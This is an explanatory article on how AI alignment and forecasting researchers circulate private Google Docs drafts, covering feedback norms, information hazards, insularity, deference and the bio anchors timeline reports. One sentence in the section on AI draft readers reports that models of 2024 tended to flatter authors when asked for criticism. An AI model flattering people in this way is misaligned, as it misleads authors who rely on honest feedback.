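# Private Google Docs in AI alignment and forecasting research

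## How private drafting works and why researchers prefer it

Researchers in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), AI governance and forecasting often show drafts to a few invited readers before anyone else can see them. They usually do this in Google Docs, where readers can attach comments to particular lines. This stage, a private draft round, can last for months, and some documents never leave it. Much of what is published appears on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research.

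On 12 January 2019 Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked there why so much of the field's discussion was happening in private. Authors had been inviting Dai to comment on drafts about AI safety, and these drafts quickly drew comments, often ten times as many as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some of the commenters almost never posted in public. Some comments only pointed out typos, but Dai thought many were substantial, and it seemed a waste that the public would never read the ones an author left out. Dai preferred to comment in public and had trouble understanding people who preferred to comment privately.

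The tenfold figure is an impression. Dai saw only some private drafts, by invitation, and those were probably more ambitious than the typical post, so the documents themselves may explain part of the gap. Still, none of the seven answers to the question disputed the pattern.

### From first readers to publication

The fullest description of the procedure came from Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong. The author writes a first version and shows it to one or two people to check that nothing is badly wrong. Raemon described this step for plans, which the researcher Andrew Critch had been urging people to draft this way, but the author of a paper can also start like this. Some authors then invite several groups at once, while others go to one group after another, choosing each for its ability to criticise a particular aspect of the idea.

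A reader who objects to a sentence can select it and attach a comment. The author and other readers reply underneath, so an argument about one step of the reasoning stays next to that step. Readers can also suggest edits, which others can comment on and the author can accept or reject. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made an exception during a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* reproduces his Google Doc with the inline comments in a separate colour.

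In a shared document, Raemon wrote, the author revises while responding to comments, until very little is left to do. On a blog, the author has to set aside time to turn comments into a second draft, then wait to hear whether it meets the objections. Writing a second draft also feels a bit odd once a post has been published.

The author decides when to stop. Holden Karnofsky, in a post written while he headed Open Philanthropy, the large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, said he tells readers when he expects to publish by default, corrects what they show to be inaccurate, will usually wait a reasonable time if they ask, and gives nobody editorial control. Afterwards, the only public trace of the readers' comments may be a line of thanks, like the one at the top of his post to a named reader and "several of my coworkers". Other drafts stay unpublished. Dai knew of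 important ones, and Elo, a LessWrong user who answered the question, admitted to having some too.

A round of private comments can also be very large. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI published in April 2025, went through dozens of revisions as a Google Doc and received comments from about a hundred people in companies, nonprofits, universities and government before its release. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and generally favours public discussion, called this the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project. The authors also sent the later readers a supplement with their model of AI timelines, but almost none of them looked at it. A critic later published objections to the model that no private reader had raised.

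### What a careless remark costs

Several people who answered Dai described the drawbacks of sharing half-formed thoughts in public. ESRogs, another LessWrong user, guessed that people do not want to go on record with an off-the-cuff thought, especially if they represent an organisation. Lukas Gloor said that polishing a comment for a public forum makes it take three to five times as long to write, which often removes the motivation to write one at all. A remark that AIs might carry out some complicated sequence of actions does no harm among people who know Gloor well, but in public Gloor would feel a strong urge to hedge it, for fear that strangers would infer weirdly confident views about the future. If Gloor's estimate of the extra time is anywhere near typical, that alone could explain a good part of the gap Dai described, since a reader with an hour can leave several rough comments or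 one polished one.

Raemon described how critics pick on a loose phrase when a rough comment appears in public, some because they have missed the point and some because they want to lower the writer's standing. The writer can then spend hours defending something that was never the main idea, or stay silent and look evasive. Onlookers can't tell that the writer has already answered the same objection ten times.

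Replying in the same thread, Habryka proposed a more general rule. More collaborative ways of talking need more trust, and a conversation tends to settle near the level that the least trusting pair of participants can support. A new reader can therefore lower the level but not raise it. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of readers: ten people make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. By choosing whom to invite, an author can avoid including a pair whose lack of trust would put everyone else on guard. Habryka thought voting scores on comments could help a public forum somewhat by giving trusted members more weight, but doubted that technical fixes could completely solve the problem.

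The best source on why authors prefer private drafting is Thrasymachus, a pseudonymous user who both practised and defended it. Thrasymachus argued that an author usually knows who is likely to improve the work, and that sharing the draft widely almost certainly lowers the average quality of the feedback. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which authors don't owe to everyone who comments on a public post, so invited readers have more reason to make an effort. A friend can also catch an embarrassing mistake, or a sentence that someone could construe as objectionable, before it enters the permanent record.

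Dai found commenting in these documents more stressful than commenting in public, for fear that a dumb remark would stop the invitations. Raemon considered this a significant correction and concluded that authors may feel safer in private documents than commenters do.

### Privacy or software?

Researchers prefer private drafting partly because of Google Docs itself. Raemon thought it much better than forum software for this kind of work, partly because a comment with a fixed place on the page is easier to keep in mind, and ESRogs also listed line-by-line comments as a main attraction. But Thrasymachus pointed out that the practice is older than Google Docs, and inline comments can also be public, as Ngo's published document shows. Elo tried leaving draft-style mark-up on other people's posts, and it was badly received. Raemon thought this was because those people had not opted in, whereas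 someone who shares a draft is already in the mood to revise. Raemon had also noticed that the same people talk differently on Facebook and on LessWrong, which suggests that the audience matters too.

LessWrong has since closed much of the feature gap with Google Docs. It already had shareable drafts in 2019, as Dai noted. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, an announcement from 2026, describes automatic saving in real time "like Google Docs", along with inline comments and suggested edits. An author can now run a whole draft round privately on the forum. Most likely, the software makes a round easy and orderly, and privacy is why people speak freely in it.

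All of this evidence is self-reported. The people who answered Dai chose to answer, and several of them already worked in private documents. Nobody shared the same draft with invited readers and with the public and compared the comments. The answers are good evidence of why these people work as they do, but much weaker evidence that private criticism is better.

Thrasymachus proposed privacy only for the early stage of writing. A small network would refine drafts while the stakes are low, and the author would then publish the result and put their reputation behind it. Thrasymachus liked public discussion at that point to be fairly adversarial, because the chosen readers may have been an echo chamber and missed a key objection. This defence of private drafting depends on eventual publication, so it does little to justify the privacy of drafts that are never published.

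### Information hazards

Some authors keep a draft private because it may contain an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm. In this field, the usual worry is that an idea will help people build more powerful AI faster than anyone can make it safe. In 2018 Nate Soares announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, would keep its research undisclosed by default, so that researchers would not have "walls inside their minds".

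One LessWrong post made an extreme version of this argument, that researchers should share ideas about AI only in private, among people they trust. The post argued that far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, that they have more money, and that the outcome depends on which group finishes first. An author should therefore ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and according to the post, almost no result does. The post acknowledged that no infrastructure for private sharing existed and advised readers to keep their ideas to themselves.

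Most replies said this overstated the danger. The user leogao argued that ideas which greatly help capabilities are hard to come by, and that a researcher without a strong reputation will struggle to get anyone to act on one. The field has more ideas than it can test, so the valuable thing is knowing which are correct. Another commenter roughly estimated that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to full-time capabilities work would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10%. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, the harm would far outweigh the benefit of preventing leaks.

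The calculation assumes that no safety result helps capabilities work much more than an ordinary capabilities result does. One objector offered reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it had helped OpenAI turn text predictors into a very useful product. The commenter who did the calculation doubted the example. Even a firm opponent of the post allowed that someone who finds a simple trick for better training, and confirms it in experiments, should think again before publishing. That seems the right place to draw the line, because the hazard argument is strong for a tested technique but fairly weak for an essay about how alignment might fail, which often circulates as a private draft first.

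*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a LessWrong post from September 2022, noted that informal networks already shared documents to some extent but that this was difficult to scale up safely. The post gave the hypothetical example of an independent researcher who stumbles on a way to train models much faster and has no trusted contacts to tell. It proposed a shared hub where anyone could easily submit work but few people could read it, with stricter permissions for more sensitive material. The proposer then put the idea to about a dozen people in the field and found no one enthusiastic about coordinating the hub. The proposer also expected staff of large organisations to submit only work they would be willing to publish openly. Sharing documents with friends may persist because it needs no administrator.

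### A funder's reasons to say less

Karnofsky came to favour private criticism by a different route. In 2007 he wrote that large foundations were guilty of mind-blowing arrogance for keeping their reasoning confidential. He believed insight was so widely spread that the way to find it was to broadcast one's views and invite everyone to respond, and that foundations had little to lose by doing so. More than nine years later, he explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had changed his mind.

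For nearly a decade he and his colleagues had published their reasoning in detail, but he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised a new consideration and changed their views. The useful criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the staff. The drawbacks of publishing had turned out to be greater than he expected. A good reputation helps an organisation hire, keep its staff and reach experts, and he thought many people looked for chances to quote the organisation in bad faith. Careless public writing could also damage relations with the people who gave the best feedback.

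Karnofsky himself raised a rival explanation, that outsiders want openness and insiders no longer need it, and granted that it was partly right. He also allowed that his organisation might have failed to learn from outside critics because of its own flaws. A team that could not make sense of unfamiliar objections would report learning little from them, even if some were good.

Karnofsky kept publishing anyway, partly because he wondered where the next generation of informed critics would come from if every substantive conversation took place offline. Commenters asked whether he was counting the benefits to others. One argued that although an organisation may learn less from the public as it becomes more expert, the public learns more from it. Another said that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved months of duplicated work. This objection applies less when a private draft is later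 published. Karnofsky's own rule was to have at least one other person, and usually many more, read a piece before he posted it.

### AI as a draft reader

An author can now get criticism from an AI without asking another person. In 2024 the essayist Gwern wrote in *Virtual comments* that asking a model for generic criticism of a post was hardly worthwhile, because the models of the time tended to flatter the author or state the obvious. Opinion has since become more favorable, and even *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an exception for feedback on drafts. LessWrong's new editor lets an author give an AI agent a link to a draft, and the agent can then leave comments and suggested edits as a human reader would. The site requires authors to label text that a model has written or heavily edited, but not arguments they developed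 with a model's help, so a reader of the finished post may never learn that an AI gave feedback on the draft.

The best data on the quality of AI feedback come from scientific journals. Experts rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from the *Nature* family, some by human reviewers and some by AI, for correctness, significance and sufficiency of evidence. A reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored 60.0% on all three combined, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. 26% of the issues were raised only by AI reviewers. The overlap between two AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between two humans, so an author who already has one AI reader gains less from a second than from another person.

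None of these writers reports dropping human readers, and nobody seems to have counted how many authors now ask a model first. The organisers of a new journal for alignment research plan to show human reviewers an AI report on the paper, but only after the reviewers have filed their own, so that the AI report does not anchor their opinions.

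## Choosing the readers, and who is left out

An author who drafts in private has to choose who sees the document. Thrasymachus relied partly on existing relationships. Asking for comments can strengthen such relationships, which makes the next request easier.

Authors have practical reasons to prefer readers they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants to his new team, described one in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in Transformer, a publication about AI. He can just message someone he knows, but he has to vet a stranger first. An author has even less reason than an employer to vet strangers, since the author would gain only a few hours of someone's reading.

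Employers also influence who reads a draft. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that one of the main reasons AI safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A researcher who believes this probably won't look far for draft readers either. Some companies also add readers the author didn't choose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, so a company researcher can have many readers and still get little criticism of the argument.

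### How early access leads to more access

People who read drafts learn the arguments months before the public does. They can follow the next draft more easily, and their comments are more likely to raise something the author hasn't already settled. The author remembers who made good comments and asks them again. Someone equally able who sees only published work may spend a week developing an objection that the author answered in the comments on a draft the year before. This can exclude people without anyone intending it, and eventually it becomes hard to tell how much of an insider's advantage comes from ability and how much from early access to drafts.

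Insiders can be years ahead of outsiders. In an old online exchange, someone who had posted ideas about AI strategy asked why insiders had never written these arguments down if they already knew them. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that strategy meetings there quickly turned to arguments that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky had known for more than five years. Someone who had been running the organisation had tried many times to get them written up. More money would not have made the insiders write faster, and paying other people to interview them and take notes mostly failed. Outsiders can therefore miss an argument simply because writing it up takes work, but that is a weaker excuse for not sharing a Google Doc, which is already written.

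Nobody seems to have measured who reads whose drafts in AI safety, but economists have studied this in their own field. They usually thank the people who commented on a paper, so the acknowledgements record who read it. *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics* (Rose and Georg, 2021) uses these records to map the network of authors and commenters. The hand-checked data cover 14,531 researchers and come from the acknowledgements in all research papers published in six finance journals between 1997 and 2011.

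Informal help was the norm, and it was often reciprocal. Women appeared in the acknowledgements less often than comparable men. Rose and Georg predicted the academic impact of researchers and papers better from this network of informal help than from the network of co-authors. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, a researcher's position in the network predicts both her later productivity and the impact of the papers she comments on.

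The reciprocity fits the account of how invitations lead to more invitations. The predictions are harder to interpret. Good commenters may improve papers, but well-connected people may also receive the most promising drafts, or choose to read only those. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect record, since an author may thank a famous person for a brief remark.

*Comments are welcome* (2020) comes closer to separating the effect of feedback from the quality of the original idea. Economists finishing a PhD choose one of their projects as a "job market paper" to show employers, and the study treats this choice as a signal of the project's original quality. It covers 2,067 candidates from top US departments who entered the job market between 2000 and 2018, and compares each candidate's chosen paper with the other projects they could have picked. Presenting a paper at a top economics department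 helped it get into a better journal more than presenting it elsewhere did.

This supports Thrasymachus's view that it matters who the critics are, and suggests that people without access to good critics are at a disadvantage. But a candidate's choice of project is a rough measure of the project's initial quality, and top departments may invite the speakers whose work is already going well. The connections that got the author the invitation may also impress journal editors.

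### Getting in from outside

Thrasymachus thought the biggest problem with private drafting was that some people who could give useful early criticism, or who had good drafts of their own, might never get into a network, and suggested that insiders look for good public posts and comments. If Alice sees Bob make good remarks on a forum, she is more likely to show him her next draft or agree to read his. The AI Alignment Forum admits members in a similar way. Transformer reports that authors must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough.

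Another participant replied that insiders could look out for such people but generally don't. Wei Dai's experience supports this. Dai had been posting ideas about AI strategy in public, but few strategy professionals engaged with them. David Kristoffersson, a strategy researcher, put this down to incentives and habit. Professionals felt no particular pressure to discuss their work on LessWrong and did not see its users as their main peer group. Those at OpenAI or the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, already had colleagues who could give them quick feedback. Dai was a well-known contributor by then, so a newcomer would presumably find it even harder to get noticed.

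Dai raised this in the comments on an article by Kristoffersson and two co-authors, which called for more research on strategy for reducing existential risk. Someone had recently told Dai that a "fair bit" of strategy and governance research was happening in Google Docs at organisations like those two. Dai was not part of these discussions and guessed from the article's acknowledgements that its authors weren't either, which one of them confirmed.

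Dai saw three options: try to join the private discussions, press for a public forum and invite the insiders to it, or start a parallel discussion in public. If resources and information hazards were no obstacle, Dai preferred the parallel discussion, because each way of organising research has its own biases and a second one might avoid the blind spots of the first. Dai noted that Bitcoin had come out of informal online forums. Kristoffersson thought ten active people would be enough for a lively discussion.

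One commenter thought prudent funders would stay away, because good public strategy work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. When someone offered Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* as an example of good public work, the commenter answered that a private process can produce something worth publishing, and doubted that public discussion would have led to that report. The report had started as a collection of Google Docs. This example supports private drafting, but it doesn't show that the drafts had to go to those particular readers.

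In the 2019 discussion of private drafts, Dai described joining a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only after finding out about them by accident and asking for an invitation. Outsiders can't ask to read a draft they have never heard of, so Dai may have missed others.

People who were invited could still feel pressure. Dai feared losing future invitations, and with them many good arguments and some entire articles. Dai also felt a need to make a good first impression on the other readers, some of whom were strangers because they never posted in public. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had felt this too, though neither strongly nor often. Raemon expected to feel the same among people who were unfamiliar or of higher standing, but found it dramatically different among people Raemon already knew well. If this pattern holds generally, newcomers get less out of an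 invitation than insiders do, because they hold back the rough thoughts that private drafting is supposed to encourage.

Evan R. Murphy, another commenter, suggested that Google Docs should let people hide their comments from everyone but the authors, or hide their names from other commenters. Either setting might reduce the anxiety, but would also make it harder for a newcomer to impress the other readers, who are most likely to send the next invitation.

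### What the governance documents assumed

Dai later got to see some of the non-public work on AI governance, a small sample that Dai thought was at least somewhat representative. In all of these Google Docs, the writers seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical safety would be enough to build advanced AI that was both safe and competitive, meaning that developers who took care would not fall behind those who didn't. On this assumption, the main problem for governance is a race to the bottom, in which some developers spend too little on safety to get ahead.

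Meanwhile, technical safety researchers were discussing whether any feasible investment would achieve this. If none would, preventing a race is not enough, and at some point countries would have to coordinate to stop, limit or slow the development or use of more capable AI. Governance researchers who assume that some feasible investment would work will not be working out how countries could coordinate.

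Dai described this gap in public without releasing the documents and asked whether the impression was correct. Two people agreed. One thought it fitted governance researchers who were not very involved in technical alignment, except the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other suggested convincing researchers at the main organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible and asking them to tell their colleagues in governance.

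Dai doubted it would be that simple, because technical researchers were also keeping their doubts private. Dai knew of at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because the problem, or at least the organisation's approach to it, seemed too hard. Another had privately admitted having little idea how their research would eventually contribute to safe, competitive AI, and as far as Dai knew had never said so publicly. Dai thought most safety researchers probably did not see it as their job to produce evidence that the problem was hard, and governance researchers might dismiss the few who spoke up as outliers. Someone replied that their impressions were very different but that the two of them could not settle the disagreement without discussing specific people, and the exchange ended there.

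The case counts against the claim that chosen readers catch what matters. The documents presumably went to readers who knew about governance, and people who share an assumption are unlikely to question it. The private readers of *AI 2027* overlooked its timelines model, whereas these documents seem to have lacked readers from the neighbouring field.

This is only one case, though, and Dai's sample was small. Some authors may also have known about the doubts and set them aside. One commenter put the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai had in mind at about 5%, and was happy for a good share of governance researchers to keep working on milder, likelier measures that would build their credibility. Focusing on those measures is reasonable, but an author who does so can still state the assumption. In the documents Dai saw, comments don't seem to have led any authors to state it.

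Access to the documents let Dai notice the gap, so the case is a better argument for inviting different readers than for abandoning private drafts. Dai much prefers to comment in public, but proposed a private forum where people could discuss such doubts frankly, along with a culture in which doing so was normal.

### Trusting documents one cannot read

People who never see a private document may still hear that it supports some conclusion. They are deferring if they accept the conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasoning.

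Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020) criticized this kind of deference in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has provided much of the money for AI safety. Cremer objected, among other things, to members' trust that "secret google documents which are circulated between leaders" contained the information that justified the movement's priorities and its allocation of talent.

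Cremer thought members deferred to leaders partly because they considered the leaders more intelligent, and that this trust let leaders keep important information secret by calling it an information hazard. Members puzzled by a decision might disagree with it or might have misunderstood it, and the fear of looking slow discouraged them from asking. A hidden document makes this worse, because members can't check whether they disagree or have misunderstood.

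Her evidence was her own experience from 2015 to 2020 and what other people had told her. Some of them had read a private draft of the post and said they shared her impressions.

One commenter agreed that such trust would be bad but wasn't sure it existed. They had heard people say things like "maybe it was in one of those secret google docs", but did not think those people trusted the process. Another commenter had heard a fair number of remarks, though perhaps fewer over time, suggesting that people basically did trust it. Most were about very large documents on AI safety and strategy that allegedly existed within OpenAI and MIRI. The first commenter then agreed that many people accepted MIRI's conclusions because they assumed its internal reasoning was good, but had seen nothing similar with OpenAI.

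The second commenter defended mild deference. If someone has thought about AI timelines enough to write a 200-page document, that is some reason to give their view a bit more weight. It is only a small reason, since length is evidence of effort, and an author can put a lot of effort into a mistake. An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. If five people hold a view because they all read the same draft, their agreement does not provide five independent reasons to believe it.

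The same commenter guessed that the existing practice was significantly worse than it could be, but admitted that this was based on general considerations. The commenter thought the biggest problem was that outsiders couldn't tell how good the process was. People with no personal or working relationship with the authors would give such documents less weight, and the commenter thought they would largely be right to. Secrecy might therefore do more damage to insiders' ability to convince sceptics than it does among insiders themselves. That seems correct, and it is awkward for researchers who want governments and other scientists to act on their conclusions.

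A further reply to *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* claimed that deference was much more common among people less involved in the movement, while those closer to the work were more sceptical. If so, the people who defer most are also the least likely to have read the documents. Another commenter proposed that people who report someone's belief should also give the reason for it, so that others can dispute that reason. An author who cannot share a draft can often still share their reasons.

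### Readers from outside the community

*Doing EA Better*, a long 2023 critique by about ten anonymous effective altruists, says Google Docs and blog posts are very good for opening discussions but no substitute for rigorous studies reviewed by experts from outside the community. Unlike someone sharing a private draft, a journal editor can pick a reviewer whom the author has never met.

This is hard to arrange. The commenter who had doubted Cremer's claim about secret documents said that academic reviewers often don't care about the questions AI safety researchers study. An author may have to accept reviews that call the work useless, or rewrite it in a form that academics understand but colleagues don't. The commenter still considered peer review worth the trouble. Another commenter pointed out that journals often find reviewers among the people a paper cites, which works poorly when most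 of the relevant literature is blog posts.

A wide circle of readers can also put pressure on an author. According to *Doing EA Better*, Cremer and Luke Kemp revised *Democratising Risk*, a paper critical of the movement's approach to existential risk, 27 times, with almost as many reviewers, to make it conciliatory enough for effective altruists to take seriously. Some readers still called it combative. *Doing EA Better* also alleges that several senior figures tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend powerful funders. Its anonymous authors clearly sympathise with Cremer and Kemp, but the risk is real, because critics who see a draft have time to object to its release.

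Yet these critics also relied on privacy. Most had reached their views separately and learned only through private conversation that others agreed. They wrote together and published anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding.

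## When to publish: the bio anchors report as a worked example

An author who has shown a draft to chosen readers still has to decide when to make it public. Waiting leaves more time to fix mistakes, but it also keeps the draft from people who might spot mistakes the first readers missed, and from people who have to make decisions without it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines is a useful case because most of the steps in its release have public dates and one of its main assumptions turned out to be badly wrong.

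Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. By April 2020 her draft was complete enough for the economist David Roodman to write a review. She wrote most of the text before July, and on 18 September she released it on LessWrong as a Google Drive folder. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said that she had not fully incorporated feedback and that there might well be errors. She asked people not to share the report widely in brief form, for example by posting the main graphs on Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

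The report's conclusions reached people who hadn't read it anyway. In August 2021 Karnofsky summarized the report for lay readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, guessed that few people had read all 200-odd pages, although the results were reportedly already informing work on AI governance.

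### How Cotra arrived at 2052

Cotra first used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take with the methods of 2020. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the brain at very roughly 10^15 operations per second, and Cotra assumed that a machine would need about ten times as many. The amount of training was much harder to estimate, so she used six "biological anchors". The lowest starts from what one brain computes between birth and adulthood, and the highest from what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. According to Epoch AI, the anchors' central values run from about 10^28 operations to about 10^41. Three anchors in between, with 65% of the weight, combine the brain's processing power with trends in how much data neural networks need. The sixth uses the size of the human genome. Cotra reserved the last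 10% of the weight in case all six were too low.

She then asked when a project could afford that much training. Budgets were rising, computation was getting cheaper, and algorithms were becoming more efficient. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The model becomes affordable in the year when effective compute reaches the 2020 requirement. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the result in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

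In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said that the estimate of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should have been very uncertain before the report and should remain so after it.

### What Roodman objected to

Roodman's main criticism was that Cotra averaged frameworks that contradict one another. Suppose one method estimates the training requirement at around 10^32 operations and another at around 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). Averaging the two probability curves gives a centre of 10^34 and a wider spread than either, a factor of nearly 700. Roodman pointed out that if both methods estimate the same quantity, the Bayesian approach is to multiply the curves and rescale the result. The centre is still 10^34, but the spread shrinks to a factor of about 25, because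 only values near the middle are reasonably likely under both methods. In his view, averaging discarded the information that the frameworks should agree.

The review became public in September 2022, 29 months after he wrote it. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum soon objected that the anchors are rival guesses about what the first transformative AI will be like, not measurements of the same thing, so at most one of them can be right. If a friend will either fly, which takes two hours, or drive, which takes ten, averaging the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities open, while multiplying them could produce a confident forecast of six hours, which is wrong either way.

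The readers seem right about the mathematics, although two of them wondered whether they were missing something. Roodman had also said he was less interested in mechanical multiplication than in getting people to reconcile the frameworks. He sketched a single model combining evolution's search for a good brain with the learning that each brain does, and the readers' rebuttal doesn't undermine that suggestion. But for more than two years Cotra had a reviewer's main objection without the public's answer to it. Private criticism can be mistaken too, and publishing it lets other people check it.

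### The growth rate

Alexander revisited the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Averaging the anchors mattered little, since keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Alexander thought the forecast was too late mainly because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress, which the report put at about 30% a year and which was later measured at about 200%.

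By his figures, the assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He put the total growth needed at twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, the number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. His main source, *Takeoff Speeds Update* (Crox, 2025), gives somewhat different rates for a later model built on Cotra's, and these make the gap larger.

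| Figures from | Assumed growth per year | Years needed | Observed growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 22 | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5-fold | 30 | 12-fold | 11 |

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. She expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and capped the gains from better algorithms and cheaper chips. Her assumptions for the years just after 2025 multiply out to roughly 2.5-fold growth, close to Crox's figure. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check the date yet, but the growth rate was clearly too low.

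The 30% was based mainly on one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that training an image classifier to the same standard took about 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two or three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace, but chose not to examine it in detail and relied on a summary from a colleague, Paul.

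Slowing the rate moved it in the wrong direction, but even the paper's own figure works out to only about 70% a year. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was easy. The 200% figure is also uncertain, because MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the rate depends strongly on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison.

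Cotra had warned readers about this. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, quoted this warning and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This was mainly to support a different objection, that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. In 2022, with two more years of data than Cotra had, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for such inputs.

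The private comments are unpublished, so we can't tell whether the private readers missed this problem or pointed it out before the public did. Cotra also already knew that this was the weak part. She lacked a better estimate, and pointing out the weakness again would not have given her one.

Publishing the model let other people try their own estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, remembers going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

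### Was it the input or the method?

If Alexander is right, correcting one number would have made Cotra's forecast very good. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post from the same month, argued that the method itself was at fault. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two or so and the errors partly cancel, but they fail when someone is guessing at things they do not understand, and averaging several such guesses hides the problem. The post treated the evolution anchor as a warning sign because nematodes account for over 90% of its computation. It also attributed much of the recent speed-up to models that do more computation while answering, which Cotra had not modelled. A commenter replied that this extra computation soon becomes too expensive to change the long-run trend much.

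Another commenter thought that a large bureaucracy tends to get reports whose conclusions don't shock it, however sincere the author. Alexander had considered a similar explanation but become less convinced of it, because Cotra had little choice of data and rounding the rate up would still have left the forecast much too late. But the explanation is hard to rule out. In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040, by changing several other parts of the model, so there had been some room to reach an earlier date.

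One commenter thought there was some value in making such an estimate privately, with full awareness of its limits, but that it was a mistake to publish a number with so many caveats. In 2015 the commenter had been asked to forecast the market for carbon fibre in cars and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The published report explained this, then described possible developments and how to respond to them. Cotra could have done something similar, which would have left people with no date to quote and less to correct.

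Some problems in the report went unnoticed through years of public discussion. Cotra had estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. After the retrospective appeared, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provided little evidence about AI in 2020. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. A few months earlier, a LessWrong commenter had suggested that someone repeat the comparison for other dates, but even that was more than five years after the report's release.

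### Davidson's extra year

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, held his report back for longer. It extended Cotra's approach by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research before it can do everything a person can. Someone who did much of the engineering says the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting and addressing feedback, and checking how robust the results were. He announced the report on 23 January 2023 and still called it a draft in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023).

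The *Takeoff speeds report* thanks 27 people for feedback. They include academic economists, as well as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views were far from Open Philanthropy's. Yet Davidson made much the same mistake about algorithmic progress as Cotra, and the year of private feedback did not correct it. Hobbhahn, who had publicly guessed that progress would be faster, was one of the 27. He may not have raised the issue, or Davidson may not have been persuaded.

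Crox later put Epoch AI's measurements into the public version of the model, which moved the model's predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A second change, based on how much AI research current systems could already automate, brought the date to around 2030. Crox could make these changes because Davidson had published a working model. More months of private comments would have been much less useful than several years of new data.

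The delay also had a downside. Davidson's calculations moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander. If the early spreadsheet already suggested an earlier date, Open Philanthropy had reason to expect AI sooner more than a year before it shared the argument with outsiders. Cotra's own public update in August 2022 limited the harm.

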